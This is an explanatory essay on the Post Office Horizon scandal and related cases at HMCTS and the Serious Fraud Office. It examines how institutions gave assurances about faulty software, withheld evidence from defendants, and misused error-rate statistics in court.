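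Legacy Horizon was even more open to remote changes by Fujitsu staff. Richard Roll, who worked in Fujitsu's support centre in the early 2000s, testified that he and his colleagues regularly went into branch systems to correct data. Fujitsu's witnesses first disputed parts of his account, then conceded much of it. Staff could insert transactions at a branch's counter so that they appeared to come from the branch. The judge found that in both versions of Horizon, Fujitsu could insert, edit and delete transaction data without the sub-postmaster's knowledge or consent.

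A supplier can have sound reasons to change branch accounts remotely, because a crash can leave them in a state that nobody at the counter can correct. The people who made the changes were generally trying to help, and no evidence suggests that Fujitsu staff used the access to steal on any scale. But prosecutors treated an entry under a sub-postmaster's user name as proof that someone in the branch had made it. That inference is unsafe if an engineer elsewhere could produce the same record. To make it safe, the Post Office would have needed a complete log of every outside change, kept where the engineers could not alter it.

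Post Office and Fujitsu staff had also discussed remote access in 2010, when dealing with the receipts and payments mismatch. They considered writing the missing discrepancies back into the affected branches' accounts, but saw that this might lead to accusations of tampering and preferred to make the corrections centrally. So people in both organisations knew that such changes were possible, years before the Post Office admitted it in court.

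### What the judge decided in 2019

The two sides' experts compiled a table of 29 alleged defects. The judge accepted most of them as genuine. He found that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls in branch accounts, and that they had actually done so on numerous occasions. He gave separate answers on how robust each version was:

- Legacy Horizon, in use from 2000 to 2010, was "not remotely robust".
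- The first form of Horizon Online, from 2010 to 2017, was slightly better, but its robustness was questionable and did not justify the Post Office's confidence in it.
- The later form, from 2017, was far more robust than either.

Nearly all the prosecutions relied on the first two versions of Horizon. The Post Office had largely stopped prosecuting before it installed the version the judge viewed favourably.

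The judgment dealt with the system as a whole and left the question of whose shortfalls were false to later trials of the individual claims. Those trials never took place because the parties settled in December 2019. Most branches balanced in most weeks, and the experts disagreed sharply about how much money the bugs could account for in total. Some of the shortfalls must have come from mistakes at the counter, and a few from theft. After the judgment, the Post Office no longer had a basis for claiming to know from Horizon's figures alone which shortfalls were false and which came from mistakes or theft.

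### What the public inquiry has found about who knew

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry published the first volume of its report in July 2025. The inquiry's *Introduction* explains that Sir Wyn Williams began with the suffering of those affected and their compensation because he thought these belonged at the forefront. According to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*, he found in the volume that employees knew or should have known of Horizon's errors, and said that the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

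Williams did not say in that volume who knew that Horizon made errors and who only should have known. Someone who knew and told a court otherwise may have committed a crime, while someone who should have known may only have been incurious or badly briefed. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's former chief executive, told the Inquiry that she had been "too trusting" and had no sense of any conspiracy. Other evidence at the hearings suggested that people within the organisation knew about the errors early on. Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry to publish first findings this summer* reports that it emerged that the Post Office was aware of bugs when it rolled Horizon out.

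The answers should come in five further volumes of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's report. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams rejected publishing them one at a time because Volumes 2 to 5 are "inextricably linked" and readers need them together. Volume 6 deals with events since the group litigation. In mid-November 2026 the Inquiry had yet to publish any of the five and was still sending warning letters, which give people a chance to respond to criticism before it is published. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) reports that the police are waiting for the full report before recommending any charges.

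### How many people were prosecuted?

The published totals range from about 700 to about 1,000, partly because they count different things. The Guildhall Chambers estimate of 736 covers only the Post Office's own prosecutions. The Independent's *First tranche of final report from Horizon scandal inquiry to be published* gives more than 900 for 1999 to 2015, and Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*, an October 2026 Press Association report, gives around 1,000. These larger figures make sense if they include cases brought by other prosecutors, such as the Crown Prosecution Service, but neither article gives the basis for its figure.

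By 2025, more than 700 people had had their convictions overturned, Computer Weekly reported. Parliament quashed most of these convictions by statute in 2024, without a court examining each case. That was quick and, after so long, probably the only practical course, but it means the total can't be treated as the number of people whose shortfalls were traced to a bug.

That statute does not cover cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the benefits system. The department, with the Post Office's support, prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters over benefit fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). Whether Horizon's defects undermine those convictions depends on what other evidence the department had.

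Prosecutions were only part of the harm. By the end of September 2026, the Horizon compensation schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Even on the highest count of prosecutions, most of those people were never charged with a crime. Many had paid the Post Office money that they owed according to Horizon.

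### Capture, the program before Horizon

Some branches had similar trouble before Horizon. From 1992 to 2000 they used Capture, an accounting program that ran on a personal computer in the branch. Capture had no central data centre, so there was no equivalent of Fujitsu's keystroke log for checking a disputed balance later.

Narinder Aujla ran the Caledonia branch in Dudley. About a year after he began using Capture, his balance sheets showed losses he could not explain. He covered the small ones with his own money. When they grew too large for that, the Post Office's helpline told him to roll them over into the next week, and the total increased each time he did. Auditors put the loss at £10,000 in autumn 1996. In March 1998, a court convicted him of five counts of theft and jailed him for four months. He then repaid the £10,000 in instalments.

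In November 2026 the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent his case to the Court of Appeal. According to the commission's *Third Post Office ‘Capture’ conviction referred by CCRC*, the referral relies on a new statement from him and two reports about the Capture software. In one report, the consultancy Kroll, working for the government, found in 2024 a reasonable likelihood that Capture could create shortfalls. Solicitors for another sub-postmaster, Patricia Owen, had commissioned the other report in 1997 from a computing firm, which identified several faults that users would not necessarily notice. The commission referred her theft convictions in October 2025.

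Aujla was tried and convicted while section 69 was still in force, which is one reason to doubt that keeping it would have prevented the later defendants' convictions, at least under the House of Lords' undemanding interpretation. The Post Office wrote its letters opposing the section in 1995, the year before auditors reported the loss at his branch.

Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reported in June that the Post Office was objecting to the appeals, while an influential group told it there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe. The Criminal Cases Review Commission reported no ruling in any of the three Capture cases when it announced Aujla's referral. It had received 40 applications about pre-Horizon systems, of which it had referred four, turned down 21 and was still reviewing 12. Applicants had withdrawn another two,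 and the last turned out to concern Horizon.

The high number of refusals suggests that the commission requires more than proof that a branch used Capture. It has to see a real possibility that the appeal judges will quash the conviction, but after thirty years the disks and account books that might show what went wrong have often disappeared. In October 2026 the government announced an independent investigation into the other software that branches used before Horizon.

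## How did assurances take the place of repair and disclosure?

When somebody questioned Horizon, the Post Office usually replied that the system worked. Its managers or Fujitsu could give this assurance without opening the keystroke log. Repairing the system would have cost more and would have meant disclosing the faults to people whom the courts had already convicted.

This began around 2000, when sub-postmasters reported "phantom sales", transactions on the system that nobody at the branch had made. A Fujitsu ticket of April 2001 covered several branches, and at one of them engineers from Royal Mail, then the Post Office's parent, had seen the phantom transactions. Although this outside evidence supported the sub-postmasters, Fujitsu concluded that its product had no fault and that the operators had made mistakes. Fraser later called this conclusion "simply and entirely unsupportable",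 as the Court of Appeal recounted in its 2021 judgment on the 42 convictions.

### Pleas that protected Horizon

The Post Office also got assurances from the people it was prosecuting. Josephine Hamilton rang the Horizon helpdesk 26 times between October 2003 and June 2006, and told investigators about several inadequacies in the system. The Post Office's investigator reported no evidence of theft. The keystroke data for her branch was on a disc, but nobody examined it for bugs or signs of theft.

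In November 2007 she pleaded guilty to 14 counts of false accounting. The Post Office agreed not to pursue a theft charge if she repaid £36,644.89 before sentence. According to an internal log, she also could not blame the loss on "the computer not working properly" when pleading guilty. Another sub-postmaster, Hughie Thomas, had to accept that Horizon was "working perfectly" before the Post Office would take his plea. It imposed similar terms on Allison Henderson and Alison Hall.

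None of the four could know whether the system worked. Their silence still helped the Post Office, because a conviction in which nobody blamed Horizon looked like evidence that Horizon was reliable. In 2021 the Post Office conceded that it should not have set these conditions.

### What the Post Office wrote down in 2010

Seema Misra became a sub-postmaster in 2005. She later told the accountants at Second Sight that discrepancies appeared every day during her on-site training, although the trainer watched each transaction. In the second week the accounts were about £200 short. By her account, the trainer rang the helpline and followed its instructions, and the shortfall doubled. The Post Office found no record of the call and the transaction logs no longer existed, so the account depends on her word. The trainer could have confirmed or denied it at her trial.

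When the defence asked for Horizon data, Post Office staff objected to the cost. In memoranda of August 2009, they explained that the contract with Fujitsu limited how many requests for the keystroke log the Post Office could make each year. In January 2010 the disclosure officer in the case listed an article about Horizon's integrity as sensitive, because it "could be used as mitigation". Misra's side had supplied the article, so she lost nothing. But a prosecutor must disclose material precisely because it may help the defence, and it seems nobody corrected the officer.

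Cost also discouraged the Post Office from consulting the log in disputes that never reached a criminal court. Fraser found that it avoided the expense by working from summary figures, which were "confusing, contradictory" and had proved wrong. He accepted that it need not consult the log for every routine correction, but he could think of no sensible reason for not doing so when a sub-postmaster disputed the figure. The Post Office could make a general statement that Horizon was robust without using any of its log requests for the year.

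Misra was still awaiting trial when the Post Office's managers commissioned a defence of the system. The magazine Computer Weekly had reported sub-postmasters' complaints in 2009, and two MPs had raised their constituents' concerns with a minister. Rod Ismay, the Post Office's Head of Product and Branch Accounting, wrote *Horizon* (Ismay, 2010) in August 2010 to reply to what he called "challenges regarding systems integrity". He addressed the report to three executives and copied it to eleven other managers, including the heads of criminal law and security.

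Management wanted the report to give assurances about Horizon and to present "one side of the coin", according to evidence to the Inquiry reported in The Independent (Payne, 2023). Ismay denied that the report was a "whitewash", but admitted that it could look imbalanced. He used information from Gareth Jenkins, a senior engineer at Horizon's supplier, Fujitsu, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office executive produced one sided report*.

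Ismay concluded that both versions of Horizon were robust, and that in the disputed cases the money was missing "due to theft in the branch". He cited the record of successful prosecutions as support. He gave two reasons against commissioning an independent review. Whatever an expert concluded, defendants would still ask questions that went beyond the report. The Post Office would also have to disclose the review in court, where any sign that it doubted its own system "would mean that all criminal prosecutions would have to be stayed". The Court of Appeal might then have to look at past convictions.

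He was right that a prosecutor would have to disclose such a review. But if Horizon was as sound as he believed, disclosing a thorough review would have helped the prosecutors. His reasoning also gets worse with time, because each new conviction based on Horizon's figures gave the Post Office more to lose by checking them. Others had the same fear. A note of 12 July 2010 on the prosecution of another sub-postmaster, Rubina Shaheen, said it was vital to win because failure "could bring the whole of the Royal Mail system down". Rob Wilson, the head of criminal law, wrote in an email that year that an investigation would be imperative if Horizon had integrity issues. Computer Weekly reported that he then gave a long list of reasons not to hold one.

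Also in 2010, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss the receipts and payments mismatch, the bug that made a branch appear to balance when it did not. A note for the meeting said that the bug affected about 40 branches and that nobody had told them yet. It listed three ways to deal with the false figures and a risk for each.

| Option | Risk recorded in the note |
|---|---|
| Write the missing entry into the branch's accounts | Questions about "tampering", and about changing a branch's data without informing it |
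| Correct the central accounts, then recover or refund the money in the normal way | Branches might learn "that Horizon can lose data" |
| Leave the branch's data alone and write off the loss | "Huge moral implications to the integrity of the business", since the Post Office might owe some branches money |

The note also listed a possible effect on court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's data, and warned that the bug could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies". These risks to the Post Office's position had little to do with how hard the bug was to fix. Fraser called the note "a most disturbing document". The Post Office told him it had corrected the accounts "in the ordinary course". He answered that this was true only if the ordinary course included hiding the reason for the correction from the sub-postmaster.

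Misra's trial followed that autumn. The mismatch bug could not have caused her losses, because it was in Horizon Online and her prosecution relied on data from the older system. But the duty of disclosure extends to anything that "might reasonably be considered capable of undermining" the prosecution's case. Her lawyers would have learned from the note that Horizon's operators knew of software faults that a branch could not see, and would have known what to ask for next.

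On 22 October 2010 a senior lawyer in the Post Office's criminal law division reported Misra's conviction to colleagues and copied in the press office. He wrote that the defence had mounted an "unprecedented attack" on Horizon and that the prosecution team had been able to "destroy" that attack. He hoped the case would dissuade other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon". Eleven days later, a legal executive on another prosecution noted that he had not mentioned the case to the defence solicitors and added, "They can find that out for themselves".

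### New readers for an old report

On 12 January 2012 the Post Office's board asked for an assurance that there was no substance in the press criticism of Horizon. Part of the answer was that the business had "won every criminal prosecution" in which it had relied on the system's integrity. Those wins were weak evidence that Horizon was reliable, because the defendants had not seen Fujitsu's fault records, and some had been able to plead to a lesser charge only by agreeing not to blame the computer. The Court of Appeal observed that the longer the Post Office withheld material, the more it could rely on the results of withholding it.

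Ismay's report was also still in use. In March 2012 he sent it to the company secretary, Lyons, who forwarded it to three senior colleagues with a message that read only "fyi" (Lyons, *Horizon Integrity*, 2012). Ismay had titled the report a response to challenges, but it now circulated under the subject line "Horizon Integrity - Final report". The emails gave the report's date, August 2010. Neither mentioned that management had asked for only one side of the argument, or that Fujitsu had supplied information for it.

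Six days later the Post Office separated from Royal Mail and took over responsibility for prosecuting sub-postmasters. Nobody briefed the incoming directors and executives on this role, or on how much the prosecutions depended on Horizon data. The Post Office's barrister admitted this in closing submissions published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024). Directors who didn't know these facts had little reason to ask what evidence supported a statement that Horizon was robust.

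In July 2012 the Post Office finally appointed an outside firm, Second Sight, to review the problems. Its 2013 interim report raised concerns about bugs, how the Post Office investigated shortfalls and how it treated sub-postmasters. The firm concluded that in some circumstances Horizon could be systemically flawed from a user's point of view. This criticism was qualified, but it went well beyond anything in Ismay's report. According to the Post Office's own submissions, its executives were defensive from the start, and the board failed to scrutinise either the interim report or management's update on it. The board was worried enough about claims for wrongful prosecution that the company notified its insurers.

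An incident from July 2013 suggests how the executives' attitude affected staff below them. A sub-postmaster reported that Horizon had put a "phantom cheque" into his accounts, and talked of going to his MP. Somebody asked whether to investigate before the MP did. A senior official replied that this would need more details and Fujitsu's help, and that "we have enough on with people asking us to look at things". Fraser thought the reply showed "the most dreadful complacency".

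### Fujitsu's witness statements and the Clarke advice

While Second Sight was investigating, the Post Office kept prosecuting, and Jenkins kept providing statements for it. He ended most of them with a sentence declaring his full belief that Horizon would record whatever data it received accurately and account for it correctly.

An engineer may sincerely believe a sentence like this, but it is of little use to a court because it expresses a belief about the whole system and gives no information about the defendant's branch or the weeks in question. A reader can't tell from it whether anyone had looked at the log. A jury would probably have taken it to mean that an engineer who knew Horizon well had found no reason to doubt the shortfall.

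On 15 July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister at a firm of solicitors that handled the Post Office's prosecutions, advised it in writing to stop using Jenkins as an expert. He had gone through statements dated between October 2012 and April 2013. Jenkins, he wrote, had known since September 2010 of at least two bugs in Horizon Online and had mentioned neither. One of them was still in the system, and Fujitsu would not remove it before October. Clarke drew two conclusions for the Post Office itself:

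- It was in breach of its duty as a prosecutor, because it had not disclosed the bugs to defendants who should have known about them.
- The duty did not end with a conviction, so it still owed disclosure to people whom the courts had already sentenced. A review of past prosecutions was already under way on his advice.

Clarke had also recommended a single hub to collect every report of a Horizon defect, so that prosecutors could find what they needed to disclose. The Post Office agreed and set up a weekly conference call. After the third call, Clarke wrote a second advice, dated 2 August. People had told him that someone had ordered the minutes of an earlier call to be "shredded". He had also heard that the Post Office had received advice that anything left out of the minutes would not have to be disclosed. Clarke replied that this was wrong in law, and that a decision to avoid keeping such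 records might amount to a conspiracy to pervert the course of justice.

He was reporting what others had told him, so the advice does not establish who gave the instruction or whether anyone carried it out. But it does show that, within weeks of the start of a measure meant to bring about disclosure, some participants did not want to record it. The convicted sub-postmasters did not see either advice for seven years. Fraser never had the first one, because the Post Office disclosed it only in November 2020, during the criminal appeals.

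By then the Post Office had argued throughout the group litigation that Horizon was robust. Mr Latif, a sub-postmaster whom it had trusted to train others, testified against it. He said he had moved £2,000 between two terminals by the usual steps and the money had vanished from the system. The Post Office called a witness who said this could not have happened. Fraser believed Latif and compared the Post Office's approach to "maintaining that the earth is flat".

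### Did the people giving the assurances believe them?

The Post Office's barrister told the Inquiry that its senior managers had little experience of computing when Horizon was introduced. They came to assume, mistakenly, that the system had no bugs and that user error or dishonesty explained every problem. By the Post Office's account, junior staff did not feel able to raise concerns with their managers, and the lawyers failed to show the board Clarke's first advice because they did not collectively grasp its significance, not because anyone was trying to hide it.

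In the Court of Appeal, the Post Office also pointed to Fujitsu's assurances. It had delayed the introduction of Horizon until Fujitsu assured it that the early faults were resolved, as a careful customer would. Its barristers asked the judges to say when it had stopped being reasonable to believe Fujitsu, and argued that a prosecution in 2001 should be judged less harshly than one in 2010.

The judges rejected that distinction. Reports of unexplained shortfalls had continued from 2000 onwards, so nobody could assume that the initial problems were over. The Post Office had a right to the information it lacked, and saving money did not excuse its failure to ask for it. The judges found that the Post Office, as an organisation, "knew that there were serious issues about the reliability of Horizon". They made no finding on whether any particular person truly believed in the system or had suppressed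 doubts, and they left open whether any witness from the Post Office or Fujitsu had lied.

Only some of the documents fit sincere belief. Ismay wrote as someone who thought Horizon was sound, and he told the Inquiry that his report had been a chance to discover the truth "a decade earlier than we did". Dave Smith, the managing director who received it, told the journalist behind Post Office Scandal's *The Ismay Report* that he did not remember it. The note on the mismatch bug is much harder to read as sincere, because its writer knew of a fault and listed the drawbacks of letting branches know about it. The explanation for keeping Clarke's advice from the board is also weak, since the advice stated the breach of duty plainly and its readers were lawyers. However, the Post Office let the review of past cases go ahead, which people intent on hiding the problem might have stopped.

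Jenkins, the Fujitsu engineer, worked for the system's supplier, so he could not have been an independent expert. The parties dispute whether the Post Office ever used him as one. His blame depends partly on how he was used and how he understood his role, but the defendants were entitled to hear about the bugs either way.

The assurances would have been no more reliable if the people giving them had sincerely believed them. Someone who is certain that a system works has no reason to pay for the log, and without the log they won't find evidence that they are wrong. The Post Office now accepts that it must prove that a discrepancy is a real loss before asking a sub-postmaster to pay. It also told the Inquiry that it publishes each Horizon defect to branches within 48 hours of identifying it, and that a sub-postmaster can dispute a figure by pressing a button on the screen.

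### The courts' own software

HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which administers the courts in England and Wales, gave an assurance before it had checked very much when its own software made evidence disappear from view. It did so even though it was not trying to convict anyone or collect debts.

The courts service's software stores the files that judges and lawyers use in civil, family and tribunal cases. A fault could hide documents, so medical records or other evidence might be missing from the file at a hearing. The BBC's *Courts service 'covered up' IT bug that caused evidence to go missing* revealed this in August 2025, drawing on a leaked internal report. Senior technical staff had been giving warnings since 2019. The tribunal that hears appeals over benefits and child support was probably the worst affected.

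A March 2024 briefing for the chief executive shows that HMCTS at first rated the risk as high and thought an effect on case outcomes "very likely". A team then manually checked part of the tribunal's latest three months of cases, although the fault had probably existed for years. It identified 609 cases with possible problems and examined 109, one of which had a "potentially significant impact". HMCTS lowered its risk rating to low and decided that it needed "no further checks". This left 500 suspect cases unexamined, along with all cases from before those three months.

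Managers also decided not to inform judges and lawyers, as this was "more likely to cause more harm than good". Judges who don't know that documents may be missing are less likely to ask about them. An employee then made a formal whistleblowing complaint, and an IT specialist from the Prison Service led a second investigation. The investigation concluded in November 2024 that HMCTS still did not know how much data the fault had corrupted, or whether it had changed any result.

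When the BBC published its story, HMCTS said its internal investigation had found "no evidence that any case outcomes were affected". This was defensible on a narrow reading, because a potential impact is not a changed outcome. But readers could not tell from the statement how few cases the finding was based on.

HMCTS had a better argument, reported in the Law Gazette, based on how hearings work. In benefit appeals, the department that made the original decision prepares a bundle of documents, and the appellant can add to it. In child protection cases, the local authority's lawyers usually prepare one. These bundles are separate from the faulty software, so everyone can check the file against them. HMCTS claimed that even if a document were missing from the bundle, somebody would notice at the hearing, but that depends on the people there knowing that the document exists.

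HMCTS then investigated further. One ministerial answer, in Parallel Parliament's *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, still reported no evidence of any effect on outcomes "to date". On 21 October 2025 the justice minister Sarah Sackman (2025), in *Social Security and Child Support Tribunal*, announced that new digital tools were analysing all of the cases from the affected period, about 700,000. In a first sample of 455 potentially affected cases, staff had found one in which a judge confirmed that a missing document could have affected the result. HMCTS told the parties they could ask for a new hearing.

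One case in 455 supports the claim that serious harm was rare, though the ratio can't be applied to all 700,000 cases because HMCTS had picked the 455 as suspect. That one case also disproves the August statement that parties and judges "always had access to the documents they needed". Someone lost the chance of a properly informed decision, and would not have learned of it if the decision to make no further checks had stood. The work later extended beyond the tribunals. In *Correspondence from Nick Goodwin, Chief Executive of HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, Goodwin (2026) wrote to Parliament's Justice Committee in March about data checks in civil and family cases too.

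HMCTS did better than the Post Office in one respect, since it had corrected the code by January 2025. But a full repair also required finding the cases the fault had already damaged, and HMCTS did not search for them properly until after the press had reported the story.

### The Serious Fraud Office's search software

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) prosecutes complex fraud and bribery, and may hold millions of documents in a single case. It searches them with *e-discovery* software to find the relevant ones, including those it has to disclose. Until it changed systems, it used Autonomy Introspect.

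In the summer of 2022 the SFO wrote to lawyers defending Richard Morris, a former executive of the security company G4S, that it had missed a document that helped his defence "because of the punctuation". According to his solicitor, Christopher Houssemayne du Boulay, the SFO had configured Autonomy in 2009 so that a search found a word followed by certain punctuation marks only if the search included the mark. Because of the full stop, a search for *bribe* would not find the sentence "I have paid a bribe." Six months after the letter, the SFO offered no evidence and the case ended.

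The SFO then identified 66 past cases that had used Autonomy and ended in convictions. In February 2025 its interim legal director, Matthew Wagstaff, reported in *Initial findings of our e-discovery review* that staff had initially reviewed every relevant case and seen nothing that undermined a conviction. They had examined how the original case teams built and used their search terms. Many cases were clearly unaffected, but others needed further enquiries, and the SFO expected to rerun some searches. A year later, Luxton (2026) reported in *Update on the Serious Fraud Office's e-discovery review* that only three cases remained and the result had not changed.

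How reassuring this is depends on how the SFO checked its searches. Studying the old search terms can show where the software could have missed documents, but not what those documents contained. Finding that out requires running a corrected search and reading any new results. Houssemayne du Boulay, who acts for defendants and so has reason to press the point, points out that the SFO has not made clear in how many of the 66 cases it did this. The SFO could settle the question by publishing the number.

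A second fault came to light in late November 2025. Autonomy had failed to open some container files, such as zipped folders and email archives, so their contents never reached the search system. In the prosecution of the mining company London Mining, in which Houssemayne du Boulay also defended, the unopened containers held around 600,000 files. The SFO told the court it could not be ready for trial, and later dropped the case. It thinks the fault may have affected about 20 past cases. When Luxton wrote in February, the SFO had resolved one of them and found nothing missing. In April, LexisNexis' *UK corporate crime weekly* (2026) noted that the SFO's review had still found nothing that cast doubt on earlier convictions.

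The SFO has been much more open than the Post Office was. It contacted every convicted defendant it could reach and published its progress. The Attorney General's Office and the inspectorate of prosecutors took part in the review, and an independent group oversaw it. When staff found that the SFO's current software was misreading some words, the SFO corrected the fault and told the defendants in its current court cases. So an owner can repair a system and disclose the defect without its prosecutions collapsing as Ismay had feared.

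Both faults in Autonomy nevertheless went unfixed for years, and the first came to light because of a particular defence. Some of the SFO's own specialists seem to have known how the software treated punctuation. According to Wagstaff, the SFO had explained the search function in two court cases. But nobody told Morris's lawyers when the SFO invited them to propose search terms. Houssemayne du Boulay therefore blames the SFO's procedures more than the software, and wants the SFO to obtain the external accreditation for digital forensics that dozens of police forces and other agencies already hold. The SFO's business plan for 2026–27 includes progress towards accreditation, according to Mondaq's *Eye On Economic Crime*.

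## Does a low error rate make one particular output trustworthy?

A low error rate is a good reason to trust an output picked at random, but the outputs that reach a court are the ones in dispute. An unexplained shortfall is already a sign that something unusual has happened.

A low error rate is still a serious argument for trusting an output. If defects falsify one monthly account in 10,000, anyone who trusts an unchecked account will be right 9,999 times out of 10,000. People rely on bank statements for the same reason, and checking every one would cost far more than the occasional error does. So when one person among thousands blames the computer, it is natural to think the person is more likely to be at fault.

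### Worden's calculation

Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert witness in the group litigation, quantified this argument, and the High Court (2019) quoted his reasoning at length. He based his model on the Suspense Account bug, which copied old entries back into some branches' accounts, and assumed that it cost a branch about £1,000 each time.

1. An average of 13,560 branches produced monthly accounts for 19 years. That makes 13,560 × 12 × 19 = 3,091,680 accounts, or about 3 million.
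2. The claimants' branches handled only 0.37 times as many transactions as the average branch, so Worden assumed that a bug was less likely to hit them in the same proportion. This has the same effect as spreading the bug over 8 million accounts.
3. If the bug occurred 16 times, the chance that it hit a particular claimant's branch in a particular month was 16 in 8 million, or 2 in a million.
4. For a one-in-ten chance that some bug of this kind hit that branch in that month, Horizon would need 50,000 of them, because 50,000 × 16 ÷ 8,000,000 = 0.1.

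Nobody had found anything like 50,000 bugs. Worden concluded that the claimants "cannot credibly assert that their shortfalls were caused by bugs in Horizon". He estimated that bugs could explain at most 0.4% of the about £18 million they claimed.

The arithmetic is sound, apart from a misprint that he corrected in court. The judge, Fraser, had doubts about adding the chances of different bugs, though he did not rely on those doubts. Adding is nearly exact for events this rare, and the exact answer in the last step is 9.5%, not 10%.

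The mistake was applying the result to the claimants. Worden had calculated the chance that the bug would hit a randomly chosen branch in a randomly chosen month. Suppose the sub-postmasters whom the bug did hit had complained before Fujitsu found it. By the same calculation, each complaint would have had a few chances in a million of being right, even though all of them were correct.

### Coyne's method and the judge's decision

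Jason Coyne, the claimants' expert, read about ten times as many of Fujitsu's fault records as Worden did. He looked at what had gone wrong in each case and whether it could have affected a branch's accounts. He agreed in cross-examination that he could have estimated the financial impact from these records, but called that approach "fundamentally flawed". The cost of a bug depends on what the counter is being used for when the bug occurs, so a bug that Fujitsu had recorded only on a £50 currency sale could cause a £10,000 error at another branch.

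Coyne's method could show that a bug existed and what triggered it, but not how often bugs took effect. Even counting the bugs was hard. Coyne and Worden (2019), in *Second Joint Statement of Jason Coyne and Dr Robert Worden*, tabulated the alleged bugs and noted where they disagreed. They put the number with strong evidence of a lasting discrepancy at 12 to 29. In the witness box Coyne lowered the upper figure to 13, raised it to 21 after lunch, and then settled on 22. He said he had miscounted under pressure, and Fraser accepted this.

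The Post Office's barrister compared bugs to lightning, which strikes a few people but follows the law of averages. Coyne replied that it would be very unusual for lightning to strike the same person five times. He believed that the Dalmellington bug, which recorded the same cash delivery more than once, had affected one branch five times.

Fraser rejected Worden's calculation as "wholly flawed". The claimants were not a random sample of sub-postmasters, because they had joined the case after suffering shortfalls they blamed on Horizon. The bugs did not occur at random either. The Dalmellington bug seems to have affected only outreach branches, and another bug affected only foreign currency transactions. Worden had also assumed that Fujitsu knew of every occurrence, and had relied on Horizon's "good in-service record" when the trial was meant to find out how good that record was.

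Worden answered the point about the sample by saying that the claimants had selected themselves years after their shortfalls, so their selection could not have caused Horizon "to rain bugs on them". In *This guy should never be let near a witness-box again*, the retired mathematician Jeremy Dawson explains why this does not help: a fact can be evidence of an earlier event without having caused it. Police suspicion does not cause a murder, but nobody would acquit a suspect just because there is only one homicide a year for every 100,000 people.

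The Post Office had a better argument that did not depend on a random sample. The known bugs had cost branches far less than the claimants said they had lost. Worden put the total for the Dalmellington bug at £100,000, and Coyne accepted that this was less than 1% of the claim. If Fujitsu had found nearly all the bugs and nearly all their effects, most of the claimants' shortfalls must have had other causes. That is a large assumption. After the trial, the Post Office disclosed about 5,000 earlier versions of entries in the Known Error Log, which had not been available to the experts. No court decided how much of the claimed losses the bugs caused.

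### Bayes' rule and the disputed shortfall

A court dealing with a disputed shortfall needs to know how likely it is that a defect caused it, given that the shortfall exists and nobody can explain it. In mathematical notation this is P(defect | unexplained shortfall), where the vertical bar means "given". Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the answer:

P(defect | unexplained shortfall) = P(unexplained shortfall | defect) × P(defect) ÷ P(unexplained shortfall)

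Here "defect" means that a defect has falsified that month's account. The formula gives the proportion of unexplained shortfalls that come from defects.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 3 million monthly accounts and that defects create a false shortfall in 1 of every 10,000, or 300 accounts. Suppose theft also affects 300 accounts. For simplicity, assume that every defect or theft leaves an unexplained shortfall, that no account has both, and that nothing else causes such shortfalls. Defects then cause 300 of the 600 unexplained shortfalls. Although the system is right for 99.99% of monthly accounts, a sub-postmaster with an unexplained shortfall is as likely to be the victim of a defect as to be a thief.

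Changing the theft rate changes the answer a great deal:

| Theft rate (invented) | Shortfalls from theft | Shortfalls from defects | Chance that a defect caused an unexplained shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 300 | 91% |

The system's error rate is the same in every row, so a court cannot work out from that rate alone how likely the accused is to be guilty. Even in the top row, a court that convicted everyone with an unexplained shortfall would convict 300 innocent people along with 3,000 thieves.

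If honest mistakes at the counter cause another 600 unexplained shortfalls in the middle row, the chance of a defect and the chance of theft both fall to 25%. Evidence that the computer was probably right would therefore not show that the sub-postmaster stole the money.

A prosecution expert made a similar error at the trial of Sally Clark, a solicitor convicted in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons. The expert told the jury that the chance of two natural cot deaths in a family like hers was about one in 73 million (Hilborne, 2026, *Similar miscarriage of justice to Sally Clark case “could still occur”*). That number means little until somebody compares it with the chance that a mother like her would murder two babies, which is also tiny. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions in 2003 because of undisclosed test results, but said that the statistical error would have been enough.

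Bayes' rule can also account for the Post Office's central checks. If corrections removed 90% of the false shortfalls before anyone was accused, 30 would remain in the middle row, and the chance of a defect would drop to 30 in 330, or 9%.

Evidence about the individual also matters. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that sub-postmasters hit by a defect are five times as likely as thieves to report the problem promptly. If the odds of a defect were even beforehand, a prompt report like Lee Castleton's would raise them to five to one, a probability of 83%. The real effect could be much smaller, because a thief might also report a problem as cover, but it would be wrong to ignore such a report.

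### What a court would need to know

Fraser thought that even a calculation for the average branch would require the total number of bugs, how often each had occurred and how much money was lost each time. He doubted that anyone would ever have all of this. To work out the chance that a defect caused one particular shortfall, a court would need more still:

- **Thefts proved without Horizon.** CCTV or traced money could establish a theft independently. Convictions that rested on Horizon's figures cannot be counted, because they assume that the figures were right.
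- **Mistakes by branches and by the Post Office.** Some of the Post Office's corrections were themselves wrong. On Fraser's reading of Coyne's analysis, it should not have issued 23% of the disputed corrections involving the bank Santander. Its witnesses said that it kept no data on how many disputes over corrections succeeded.
- **The branch's exposure to each bug.** This depends on whether it had an outreach branch, sold foreign currency or used several terminals, and on which version of the software it was running.
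- **Changes made from outside.** From 2009 to 2015, the logs for Fujitsu staff with the widest access showed when they logged on and off but not what they did.
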